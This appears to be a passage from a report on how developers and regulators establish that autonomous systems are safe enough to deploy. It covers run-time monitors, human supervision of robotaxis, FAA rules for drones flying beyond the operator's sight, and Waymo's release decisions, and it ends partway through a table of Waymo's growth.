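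All these calculations also hold only if the test resembles later use. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon, argued that testers usually do not know how often each situation will arise, even without an enemy. An enemy makes this worse by seeking out whatever confuses the machine. Dahm's worry about the number of situations applies here too, because testers cannot draw a fair sample without knowing what it should contain.

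Sparrow and colleagues noted, however, that armed forces already field explosives that must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic accident. Testing this statistically would take three million trials, so engineers rely on a safety case instead. Developers of autonomous systems do something similar, and they also reduce how much they have to prove in five main ways: a human supervisor, a narrow operating domain, a run-time monitor, staged release and accepted loss.

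### A human supervisor

With a person ready to step in, the developer no longer has to prove that the machine can operate safely on its own. The person may sit behind the wheel, watch through a camera or, like Waymo's remote assistants, only answer questions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car can reject their advice. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule.

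The ratio largely determines the cost. Suppose each person on duty costs $30 an hour, and a service of 3,000 vehicles has staff around the clock and gives 400,000 rides a week.

| Vehicles per person | People on duty | Weekly cost | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $15.1 million | $37.80 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $5.0 million | $12.60 |
| 43 | 70 | $0.35 million | $0.88 |

If each person supervises only one vehicle, supervision costs at least as much as an ordinary taxi driver. Once one person can supervise 43, eliminating supervision would save less than a dollar a ride, so the company has little financial reason to prove that its cars never need help. The table leaves out cleaners, mechanics and the staff who go out to stranded cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports a cost model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston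 in which labour remained a significant expense even though robotaxis cost less to run than ordinary taxis.

A high ratio of cars to staff also works only if the cars don't all need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a backlog of requests that delayed the answers and added to the congestion. The company then paused its service in the area. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Handling a blackout takes more staff than an ordinary day does, and the extra staff would sit idle nearly all year.

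Supervisors also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The car had behaved correctly until the assistant gave the wrong answer. A supervisor can instead fail to act, as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night and the safety driver behind the wheel did not intervene in time.

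Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a robotaxi's safety comes from its human supervisors. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often people help their cars, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The average one-way delay between car and assistant ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that disclosed it, and no federal standard limits it. A supervised fleet's good safety record is evidence about the cars and supervisors together, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be without the supervisors.

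### A narrow operating domain

A developer who limits a machine to certain streets, speeds or weather does not have to prove that it can handle other conditions. The limits reduce the variety of situations it faces and make the test more representative of later use. They do not shorten the test if the car must still kill fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, because the number of test miles required depends only on the failure rate and the confidence level.

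The test can be shorter where the setting makes failures less harmful. Zhao and colleagues gave the example of vehicles in fields or factories, where one failure per thousand miles might be acceptable. The basic formula then requires about 3,000 failure-free miles, and strong prior evidence can reduce this to below 1,000. Three vehicles could do this in a month, which helps to explain why a farm machine can be easier to approve than a robotaxi with similar software.

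Restricting the operating domain shrinks the market. In Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston's model, a robotaxi's competitiveness depended most on how many miles it drove in a year and the share of its time spent in productive use. A car that has to park whenever it snows earns fewer fares to cover the cost of its sensors. Extending the domain then requires some new evidence each time, as it did for the car that moved to a second city.

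The boundary can also fail to keep a machine in suitable conditions even if the machine never crosses it. The blackout changed conditions on San Francisco's streets, but the city remained within Waymo's permitted area. Engineers can map a permitted area more easily than they can list every condition that must hold inside it.

### A run-time monitor

A run-time monitor lets engineers leave the complex part of a system unproven, because a simple backup takes over when danger approaches. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner can do anything, and the car stays safe as long as the instructor takes over in time.

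A well-known example is Auto GCAS, a system that protects human pilots and that the Air Force began fitting in 2014. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert. It needed no model of the pilot's mind. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it would work the same way if the pilot were an unverified computer program. Engineers can therefore make that program more complex, or replace it, without repeating the proof.

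The difficult part is deciding when the monitor should take over, because it has to act while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so a monitor that brakes at that distance will just prevent a collision. On a wet road, the car might slow only half as fast and need 50 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would still brake at 25 metres, and the car would hit the wall at about 32 miles an hour.

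The proof is therefore only as reliable as the model of the car and its surroundings. Engineers can assume the road is always wet, but then the car will brake unnecessarily on dry days and passengers will find it slow. They also need a backup action that is always safe. An aircraft can climb away from the ground, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction may block a fire engine.

Auto GCAS also had the advantage that mountains do not move, so the computer can store a map of them. A monitor for a city car has to locate pedestrians. If it uses the same cameras and neural network as the main system, it may miss the same pedestrian. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat monitors as a way to increase confidence in a system, but still expect some confidence in the main controller itself.

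### Staged release

A company that releases cars in stages, such as ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, gathers its evidence from use. Regulators can also impose stages. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under enhanced oversight, according to Salvador.

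The early stages provide little evidence about the death rate. If a fleet drives ten million miles without killing anyone, its operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate. But a small stage limits the harm if the car is dangerous. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would kill about one person in ten million miles, compared with 30 in the full 275 million. Passengers and other road users bear this risk before anyone knows how large it is, and few of the other road users have agreed to it.

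Some faults appear only after the fleet has grown. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly for a school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), by early December the company had agreed to a software recall and had declined a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts because it believed recent fixes were sufficient. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (2026) that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

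Sparrow and colleagues warned in 2018 that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways. A software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas a bad human driver controls only one car. A good repair also reaches the whole fleet at once, but the repaired version has less of a safety record than the one it replaced.

### Accepted loss

An owner who can afford to lose machines can tolerate a higher failure rate, so the formula requires fewer trials. A loitering munition that may fail once in 100 uses needs about 300 successful trials, while one that may fail once in ten needs only 30. In return, the owner loses machines, the missions they would have completed and the weapons used up in trials. For a cheap weapon that an army needs urgently, accepting these losses may be much better than spending years on analysis.

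This works only for losses that fall on the owner. An army may accept that one munition in 100 misses and lands in an empty field, but not that one in 100 explodes while soldiers are loading it. That second risk must still meet the one-in-a-million standard for explosives. The same weapon can therefore need 300 trials for misses and an elaborate safety argument for explosions during loading. It is harder to decide which standard should apply to the chance of hitting civilians, since the people at risk have no say in the standard.

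The calculation also fails if the losses happen together. Three hundred successful launches on a quiet range are weak evidence of how a munition will perform on a battlefield where the enemy jams radio signals. A signal that confuses one munition will probably confuse all the others of the same type, so once the enemy finds one, an army that had planned to lose one in 100 may lose nearly all of them within a week.

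### Which methods had matured by 2026

Progress has been clearest with run-time monitors, at least where engineers can describe the danger with well-understood physics. Hobbs and colleagues called them the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems, with uses in road vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft. In 2025 the Department of Defense recommended them to its testers, along with structured safety arguments, simulation, formal verification and certification task by task. This guidance is evidence that testers can use the methods, but it does not show how much confidence each one provides.

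Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, has advanced less evenly. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Neural networks are not designed this way, and Hobbs and colleagues wrote that the networks' complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees. Engineers can instead check a network's commands while it runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, did this for groups of F-16s in a case study. They proved that the aircraft would not collide even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, and they did not have to verify the backup controller in advance either.

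A proof also needs a precise specification. A minimum distance between two aircraft is easy to define, but considerate driving near a school is not. The Department of Defense said in its 2025 guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test.

The guidebook also lists problems that Dahm would have recognised in 2010. Testers still do not know how components they cannot see inside will behave in untested situations. They have no settled way to judge when they have covered enough situations or to deal with software that keeps learning, and the military's measures of how well people and machines work together are still immature. Diagnosis has improved somewhat. In 2018 Sparrow and colleagues called for new instruments to show whether a bad decision came from faulty perception, faulty reasoning or a poor choice of action, and by 2025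 the guidebook included such instruments among its methods.

Hobbs and colleagues still described verification and certification as the largest barriers to autonomous control in safety-critical uses. They develop such methods, so, like Dahm, they had some reason to see the problem that way. But the gaps in existing monitors support their view. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), these monitors concentrate on collisions, road edges and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They do not check whether a vehicle can still complete its task, so a truck could avoid every obstacle and run out of fuel before reaching its destination.

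## Regulatory approval: civil drones flying out of the operator's sight

A small drone that delivers medicine ten miles away poses a narrower problem than the aircraft Dahm wrote about in 2010. Its route may be fixed, its software can be fairly simple, and it carries no people. The main danger is that it will hit a helicopter or light aeroplane whose pilot hasn't seen it. In the United States, a business needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can fly a drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so a demand for proof should delay deployment here if it does anywhere.

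### From Congress's instruction to an unfinished rule

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace. According to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, the agency has done this in stages. Its first general rule, Part 107, came in June 2016. It allows businesses to fly drones of less than 55 pounds, generally below 400 feet, as long as the operator can see the drone and watches for and gives way to all other aircraft. Before then, a business needed an individual exemption to fly a drone. In January 2021 the FAA added rules that permit some flights at night and over people without special permission.

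Flying a drone out of the operator's sight still requires a waiver of Part 107 or an exemption from other rules. A company that carries other people's goods for payment also needs an air carrier certificate, under rules that the FAA wrote for crewed aircraft. One rule requires flight manuals on board, and drone companies have to apply for an exemption, according to *Drones* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for drone carrier certificates and issued four. Alphabet's delivery company Wing and UPS received theirs in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Zipline in June 2022.

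The FAA also ran a pilot programme with state, local and tribal governments. The programme made more than 21,000 flights before it ended in October 2020. In June 2021 the agency asked an advisory committee to recommend a general BVLOS rule. The committee reported in March 2022 that it could not consider the pilot programme's lessons because the FAA had not given it the programme's final report.

FAA officials expected to publish a proposal in early 2024. Congress set a deadline of September 2024, but the proposal, Part 108, did not appear until 7 August 2025. A presidential order called for a final rule by 1 February 2026, and Congress allowed until 7 December. The FAA missed both dates. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 8 December the final rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews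 regulations, which had held it since 10 July. More than 14 years after Congress's instruction, operators still needed individual permission to fly drones out of sight.

### What an applicant has to show

An operator who wants a waiver describes the planned flights, their location and their limits. The operator also submits an analysis of the hazards and how to reduce each one, including how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's guidance did not give examples of methods it would accept. One company told GAO that it had to propose a method and wait to hear whether the FAA liked it, which made it hard to justify further spending on drones.

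FAA officials answered that industry had not yet developed standards for detect-and-avoid equipment, so the agency was still working out how to assess it. They added that waivers are exceptions to a rule, which limits how far the agency can standardise them, and that applicants are responsible for demonstrating safety.

From fiscal year 2019 through 2021, the FAA received 17,098 requests for Part 107 waivers of all kinds, including those for flights within sight. It approved about 20% and denied about 63%, and applicants withdrew or cancelled most of the rest. Officials said that most denials were for incomplete applications. Such a denial reveals little about the drone, because the operator may have had no evidence or may have had good evidence but not known what to send.

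Ten of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed had received conflicting information from different FAA offices. One company had a waiver to fly a large drone out of the operator's sight, then learned that it could no longer use that drone for the job. The FAA asked the company to apply again by another route, but a day later told it not to, because a different office would reject the request. The drone had been on the ground for several months when GAO spoke to the company.

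Part 108 would change who evaluates aircraft. In traditional type certification, the FAA itself evaluates an aircraft's design, components and performance in a wide range of conditions. The Matternet M2 became the first delivery drone to pass in September 2022. One industry representative complained that the process takes three to five years, by which time the equipment can be out of date.

Under the proposal, industry bodies would write technical standards and the FAA would decide whether to accept them. Manufacturers would test their own aircraft against the standards and, according to FlightGlobal, submit a "declaration of compliance" for the FAA to approve. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by a drone industry association, notes that this resembles the existing system for light-sport aircraft. Drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, could qualify without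 an airworthiness certificate, according to the FAA. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate for the rest.

Manufacturers would still have to produce evidence, but they would know in advance what was required, and the FAA could judge one standard instead of hundreds of separate arguments. This would help most with slow approval. It would help with missing proof only where industry can write a standard that keeps aircraft apart. The change could also impose tighter limits on some operators. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* notes that some existing waivers have no limits on geography or fleet size, whereas the proposed permits do.

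### Aircraft that do not broadcast their position

Most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B. A transmitter on a crewed aircraft (ADS-B Out) broadcasts the aircraft's position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and the drone or its operator picks up the signal with a receiver (ADS-B In). One operator said its drones can detect aircraft a few miles away, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Suppose an aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying at 30 are heading straight at each other. If the drone picks up the signal at three miles, it has about a minute to get out of the way.

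If the aeroplane has no transmitter, the drone gets no warning. The FAA requires ADS-B Out transmitters around the busiest airports and in most airspace above 10,000 feet. Crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and away from those areas do not need one, and most gliders and balloons have no electrical system to power one. Aircraft on sensitive police or military missions may switch theirs off. Hills can also block the signal at the low altitudes where small drones fly. The FAA generally forbids small drones from transmitting ADS-B because large numbers of them could crowd the frequencies that crewed aircraft use.

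Other sensors can find aircraft that do not broadcast, but each has drawbacks.

| Method | What it can find | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Aircraft that broadcast | Misses all others; depends on GPS |
| Cameras | Aircraft in view | Confuse aircraft with birds; clouds get in the way |
| Microphones | Engine and propeller noise | Pick up wind and traffic; work best in quiet, remote places |
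| Ground radar | Aircraft nearby, day or night | Short range; hard to move |

An extra sensor also makes the drone heavier, and therefore more dangerous if it hits an aircraft. FAA officials said in 2023 that the industry as a whole had not built detect-and-avoid equipment that met the size, weight and power limits of drones. The obstacle is therefore partly what the equipment can do, as well as the difficulty of proving that it is safe. Even once engineers have built a camera that doesn't mistake aeroplanes for birds, there still needs to be an accepted standard for how many aircraft it may miss.

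The FAA has approved each of these methods for at least one operator. Yet officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft, although most waivers use it. Both positions can be right if operators with waivers fly mainly where aircraft without transmitters are rare. In that case, a good record under waivers would not show that drones could safely fly everywhere.

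The flight record is also short. BEYOND, the FAA's next pilot programme, logged 48,383 BVLOS flights in its first phase, from 2020 to 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Even if none had ended in a collision, the formula for failure-free tests would give 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about one in 16,000 flights. At that rate, a service making 1,000 flights a day would hit an aircraft every 16 days on average.

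According to FAA data, nearly all of these flights also had a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the sky for other aircraft. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) describes an audit in which the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that operators had made fewer than 763 BVLOS flights in BEYOND without an observer. Even 763 flights without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about one in 250 flights. The FAA may have undercounted flights without observers, since one operator told the auditors that it had made such flights, although the FAA's records indicated that it had not.

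### A change in who gives way

The Part 108 proposal deals with the gap partly by changing the right of way. At present, a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone unless it is taking off or landing, near a busy airport, or over one of the most densely populated areas. Drones flying in busy airspace or over dense populations would need equipment to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

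An association of hang glider and paraglider pilots told the FAA in 2022 that its members could not give way to drones, because drones are hard to spot and can fly much faster than they do. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), written on behalf of crop-dusting pilots, said that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wanted every BVLOS drone to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position.

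The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half of them discussed the right of way. In January 2026, FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reopened that subject for comment. Some commenters said that meeting the proposed detect-and-avoid requirements would take prohibitively expensive technology of unproven safety value. Others wanted every low-flying crewed aircraft to carry a transmitter. Much of this disagreement is about who should pay for safety, which better test methods would not settle.

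Cheap transmitters might help drones detect aircraft that are exempt from ADS-B Out. The FAA has published a standard for a simpler beacon for these aircraft, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of the development costs. The agency also tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024. The signal weakened depending on where in the cockpit the device sat, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could compound. Some pilots also do not want to be trackable.

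### Growth within sight and beyond it

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial drones (FAA estimate and forecast) | 622,000 in 2021 | Over 1 million by the end of 2025 |
| BVLOS approvals of all kinds | 1,229 in 2020 | 26,870 in 2023 |
| BVLOS waivers issued in total | 190 by October 2024 | Over 1,000 by December 2025 |
| Drone carrier certificates | 4 by September 2022 | 6 by mid-2025 |

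The figure of one million drones is a forecast, and AVweb's *DoT Inspector General To Audit FAA Efforts On Drone Integration* gives an earlier count of about 369,000 registered commercial drones. The approvals and waivers must count different things, because there were far more approvals in 2023 than waivers by 2024. None of the rows counts deliveries. Zipline announced its millionth delivery worldwide in April 2024, but most of its work had been in Africa.

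Within the United States, drones were deployed sooner where authorities demanded less, which is the first sign to look for if approval requirements were limiting deployment. An operator who keeps the drone in sight can follow a standing rule instead of arguing each case, and businesses have acquired hundreds of thousands of drones on those terms. In 2022 the FAA forecast that the commercial fleet would reach 858,000 in 2026. By 2025 it expected the fleet to pass one million that year.

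This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules. A builder photographing a roof needs one cheap drone and a few minutes of an employee's time, whereas a delivery company needs depots, customers, maintenance staff and a reliable radio link over several miles. Fewer businesses would fly out of sight even if both kinds of flight needed the same paperwork. An operator who can see the drone also performs the task that is difficult to do with sensors.

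The second check compares deployment before and after a requirement was relaxed. Commercial use grew rapidly after Part 107 removed the need for businesses to get individual exemptions. This is some evidence that the requirement had limited deployment, though drones were also becoming cheaper and easier to fly. The FAA has not yet relaxed the main requirement for BVLOS flight, but the average time it takes to issue a drone carrier certificate has fallen from two and a half years to between six and eight months, according to McNabb.

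The FAA also seems to have started issuing waivers at a faster rate. If the Inspector General and GAO counted them in the same way, it issued more than four times as many in the 14 months to December 2025 as in all the years before. Better sensors are unlikely to explain the increase, because most waivers still relied on ADS-B In. Faster reviews and demand from police and fire departments may have contributed. A presidential order of June 2025 directed the FAA to start using AI tools to review waiver applications faster. The increase suggests that some earlier applicants, or people who never applied, had aircraft that the FAA would have accepted.

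The grounded large drone is a clear case of a finished system waiting for approval, but it is only one case. The 44 requests for carrier certificates outstanding in September 2022 are weaker evidence, because some applicants may not have had a drone ready for service. Zipline is the most informative example, and it requires a comparison between countries.

### Rwanda, the European Union and China

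Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, four months after the United States adopted Part 107. It received its American carrier certificate nearly six years later. Zipline therefore had a working delivery service to offer American customers well before it could operate a full commercial one in the United States.

But Rwanda offered easier conditions as well as a willing regulator. It has very little low-altitude air traffic, so drones are much less likely to meet aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The government was the customer, and hospitals on slow mountain roads urgently needed small, valuable packages. A safe record over Rwanda is good evidence that the drone flies reliably, but weak evidence that it can avoid a crop duster in Kansas. The six-year gap is therefore an upper estimate of how long American approval delayed the service, and some of that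 time was spent on the problem of avoiding other aircraft, which Rwanda hardly had.

The European Union, by contrast, has sorted drone flights into three risk categories since the end of 2020. In the lowest, called open, operators need no prior permission but must keep the drone in sight. BVLOS flights usually fall into the middle category, called specific. For these, the operator can either declare that the flight fits a published standard scenario or use a published method to score the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The score determines how strong the evidence must be, and a national authority then decides whether to authorise the flight. The highest category, certified, covers flights such as those with passengers, and its rules resemble those of traditional aviation.

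The American advisory committee urged the FAA to do something similar in 2022 by publishing standard scenarios and ready-made risk assessments. About half of the industry representatives GAO interviewed thought other countries were further along with their rules, although FAA officials disagreed. But a clearer route to approval does not seem to have been enough to create a mass market. By 2024 Europe had some local delivery services but nothing on the scale of Zipline's African network. European operators also share low airspace with gliders and light aircraft, so they face the same gap in detecting other aircraft.

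In China, the delivery company Meituan started regular drone deliveries in Shenzhen in 2021. China has far fewer private light aircraft than the United States, the state controls low-altitude airspace closely, and local governments have promoted drone businesses. A dense city with many takeaway orders also gives each drone more deliveries to make. Faster approval may have helped, but its effect cannot be separated from the effects of fewer light aircraft, official support and strong demand.

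Across the three comparisons, early deployment is associated with few low-flying aircraft at least as closely as with light demands for proof. This makes it less likely that the detection problem was just an American regulator's excuse.

### Cost, noise and local opposition

Cost could also explain limited deployment, but it is hard to separate from assurance because the requirement for observers raises costs. If a six-mile delivery route needs three observers at $25 an hour each, and the drones make six deliveries an hour, the observers add $12.50 to every delivery. If one person at the same wage could supervise 20 drones that each made two deliveries an hour, that cost would fall to about 63 cents. A service can therefore look unprofitable because nobody has shown that it is safe without observers. Several participants in BEYOND told the auditors that continuing to rely on observers undermined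 the economics of BVLOS flight.

Other obstacles would remain even if approval were easier. All the participants in BEYOND blamed their slow progress partly on technology and the lack of a traffic-management system for drones, which would share flight plans and keep drones apart. Two of the eight lead participants made 95% of the programme's BVLOS flights. If permission had been the only obstacle, the flights should have been more evenly spread, because all eight were in a programme that the FAA had designed to promote such flights. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November 2026 also expected the new rule to be only a starting point for commercial scale.

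There is less evidence that local opposition held drones back. When GAO asked nine community representatives about residents' concerns, seven mentioned privacy, six safety, and only two environmental problems such as noise. In Christiansburg, Virginia, where Wing and a university partner held many public meetings before deliveries began, residents viewed drones more positively than people surveyed elsewhere. Members of the Choctaw Nation in rural Oklahoma were generally enthusiastic because drones could bring medicine without having to use narrow, winding roads. These communities had volunteered for trials or received unusual attention, so opposition might be stronger in a suburb with a hundred flights a day. High-pitched noise would matter more there, and in 2023 the FAA was still developing noise requirements for drones.

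The FAA's BEYOND program set out to collect evidence on benefits and opposition, and could have provided better evidence on both. But the agency stopped gathering data on social and economic benefits after its rulemaking team decided it no longer needed them.

### Missing proof or slow rulemaking

The advisory committee had already proposed in March 2022 that crewed aircraft without transmitters should give way to drones at low altitude. The FAA was unconvinced, and told GAO that a BVLOS rule would not be feasible until industry had developed a detect-and-avoid standard. Forty-one months after the committee's report, the agency proposed a rule based on much the same idea, with exceptions for airports and dense cities. The proposed rule did not depend on a cheap, light sensor that reliably detected every aircraft, which industry had still not produced, so the FAA could probably have written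 it earlier.

In July 2024 the FAA allowed several companies to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace in North Texas, where they coordinated flights through shared software. The FAA cited this trial as evidence that industry could run much of a traffic-management system itself. A rule written in 2022 would have lacked that evidence, although the trial mainly concerned drones avoiding other drones.

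The FAA may also have held some of the missing proof in its own files. GAO found in 2023 that the agency collected a lot of information from its pilot programmes and waiver applications but had no formal process for drawing lessons from it. Its waiver database had no field to identify the more complex operations. In 2025, the Inspector General found that the flight data were still of limited use for writing rules. GAO still listed its recommendation for clearer guidance as open in 2026.

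Slow approval and missing standards made each other worse. FAA officials told GAO that waivers take a lot of work because there are no standards for detect-and-avoid equipment, so staff must judge each application separately. They also said the agency had put its limited resources into waivers and the BVLOS rule instead of planning how drones and other aircraft will communicate. More examiners would have shortened the queue, as would an accepted standard, by making each review quicker.

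By the early 2020s, slow approval was probably the binding constraint on flights in places with few unequipped aircraft. The FAA was already approving such flights one at a time, and it approved them faster once it changed its procedures. For routine flights through airspace shared with gliders, crop dusters and helicopters, the sensors were not good enough, and nobody had agreed how good they needed to be. The FAA could have permitted those flights sooner only by accepting more risk or by making other pilots responsible for avoiding collisions.

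Some drones will still have to wait after the final rule is published, because manufacturers cannot declare that they comply until there are accepted standards. The FAA's roadmap schedules work on detect and avoid until 2030, but it listed no milestones after 2026 when GAO reviewed it.

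## The developer's own release decision: driverless cars

The company that builds a driverless car is the first body that can demand proof that the car can drive itself. Some states require a permit, but no federal agency has to approve the driving software before a driverless taxi service starts, whereas the FAA must approve drone deliveries beyond the operator's sight. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls once the cars are on the road.

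In 2026, federal officials were still working out how to test driving software. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists a plan by NHTSA to ask the public how to assess the software. NHTSA expects to eventually name skills that a car must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the administration was also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. Other proposals would loosen equipment standards. One, described in Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, would allow highly automated cars without a brake pedal.

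### How Waymo decides to remove the driver

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, enters a new city in steps. Employees first drive the cars by hand. The software then drives with a trained specialist ready to take over. Next, the cars carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and then the company opens the service to the public, usually from a waiting list. Waymo opened its Dallas service to people on its list in February 2026 and to anyone with the app on 4 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders.

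Removing the specialist requires the most evidence, and much of it comes from simulation. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes two methods. In one, engineers replay recorded journeys with new software in control. In the other, the software drives a real car under supervision, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the specialist had not taken over. If the specialist brakes for a cyclist, for example, the simulation estimates whether the car would have hit the cyclist, and how hard. Replays can cover far more miles, but supervised driving is more credible because the software actually drove most of the way. Both methods depend on uncertain assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

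Engineers also test the software in simulated emergencies. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), they choose scenarios for the area where the cars will run and check the resulting collisions and serious injuries against set criteria. Waymo's benchmark is a model of a sober, attentive human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

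*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before each release. Several concern driving, such as the predicted crash rate, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians. Others check that staff have finished work such as dealing with known bugs and security weaknesses. One covers cars that stop where they shouldn't or that somebody has to retrieve.

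Waymo does not use a formula to combine the twelve results, because it does not think anyone can yet calculate a single figure for total risk. The experts in charge of each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board. The board can attach conditions to its approval, such as capping the fleet's total mileage, excluding dense fog or starting with part of the fleet.

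Waymo also has a safety case, an argument that this whole process is sound, written by employees who did not design the process. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) made the approach public in March 2023, more than five years after the first driverless rides.

Waymo does not publish its pass marks, and its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a car failed its tests or only lacks proof that it is ready. Webb and colleagues wrote that when Waymo has not established readiness, it delays the next step and works on the problems the review found. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have blocked entire releases.

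### Launch dates that companies announced

| Announced | Company | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Affordable self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | None on sale by 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in 2022 |
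| 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, for up to a million trips a day | About 4,000 vehicles and over half a million paid trips a week in November 2026 |
| 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
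| 2021 | Aurora | Driverless trucks in late 2023 | First commercial driverless trips in spring 2025 |

Google's forecast was about three years too early, and Waymo's forecast of scale was much further off. Waymo's half a million trips a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of its 2018 forecast. State approval cannot explain most of these misses, because Texas and Arizona allowed driverless cars on their roads from 2017 or 2018, and a company with a finished car could have launched there.

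### Waymo's growth from 2017 to 2026

In late 2017, Waymo began driving in the suburbs of Phoenix without anyone at the wheel. Progress over the next few years was slow. Webb and colleagues reported that the Arizona service gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in early 2020, and that only 5% to 10% of them, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

| Period | Cities open to the public | Rides a week | Driverless miles to date |
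|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 50–200 driverless (early in the year) | 74,000 (September) |
| 2023 | 2 | 10,000 (May) | 7.1 million (October) |
| First half of 2025 | 4 | 250,000 (April) | 56.7 million (January) |
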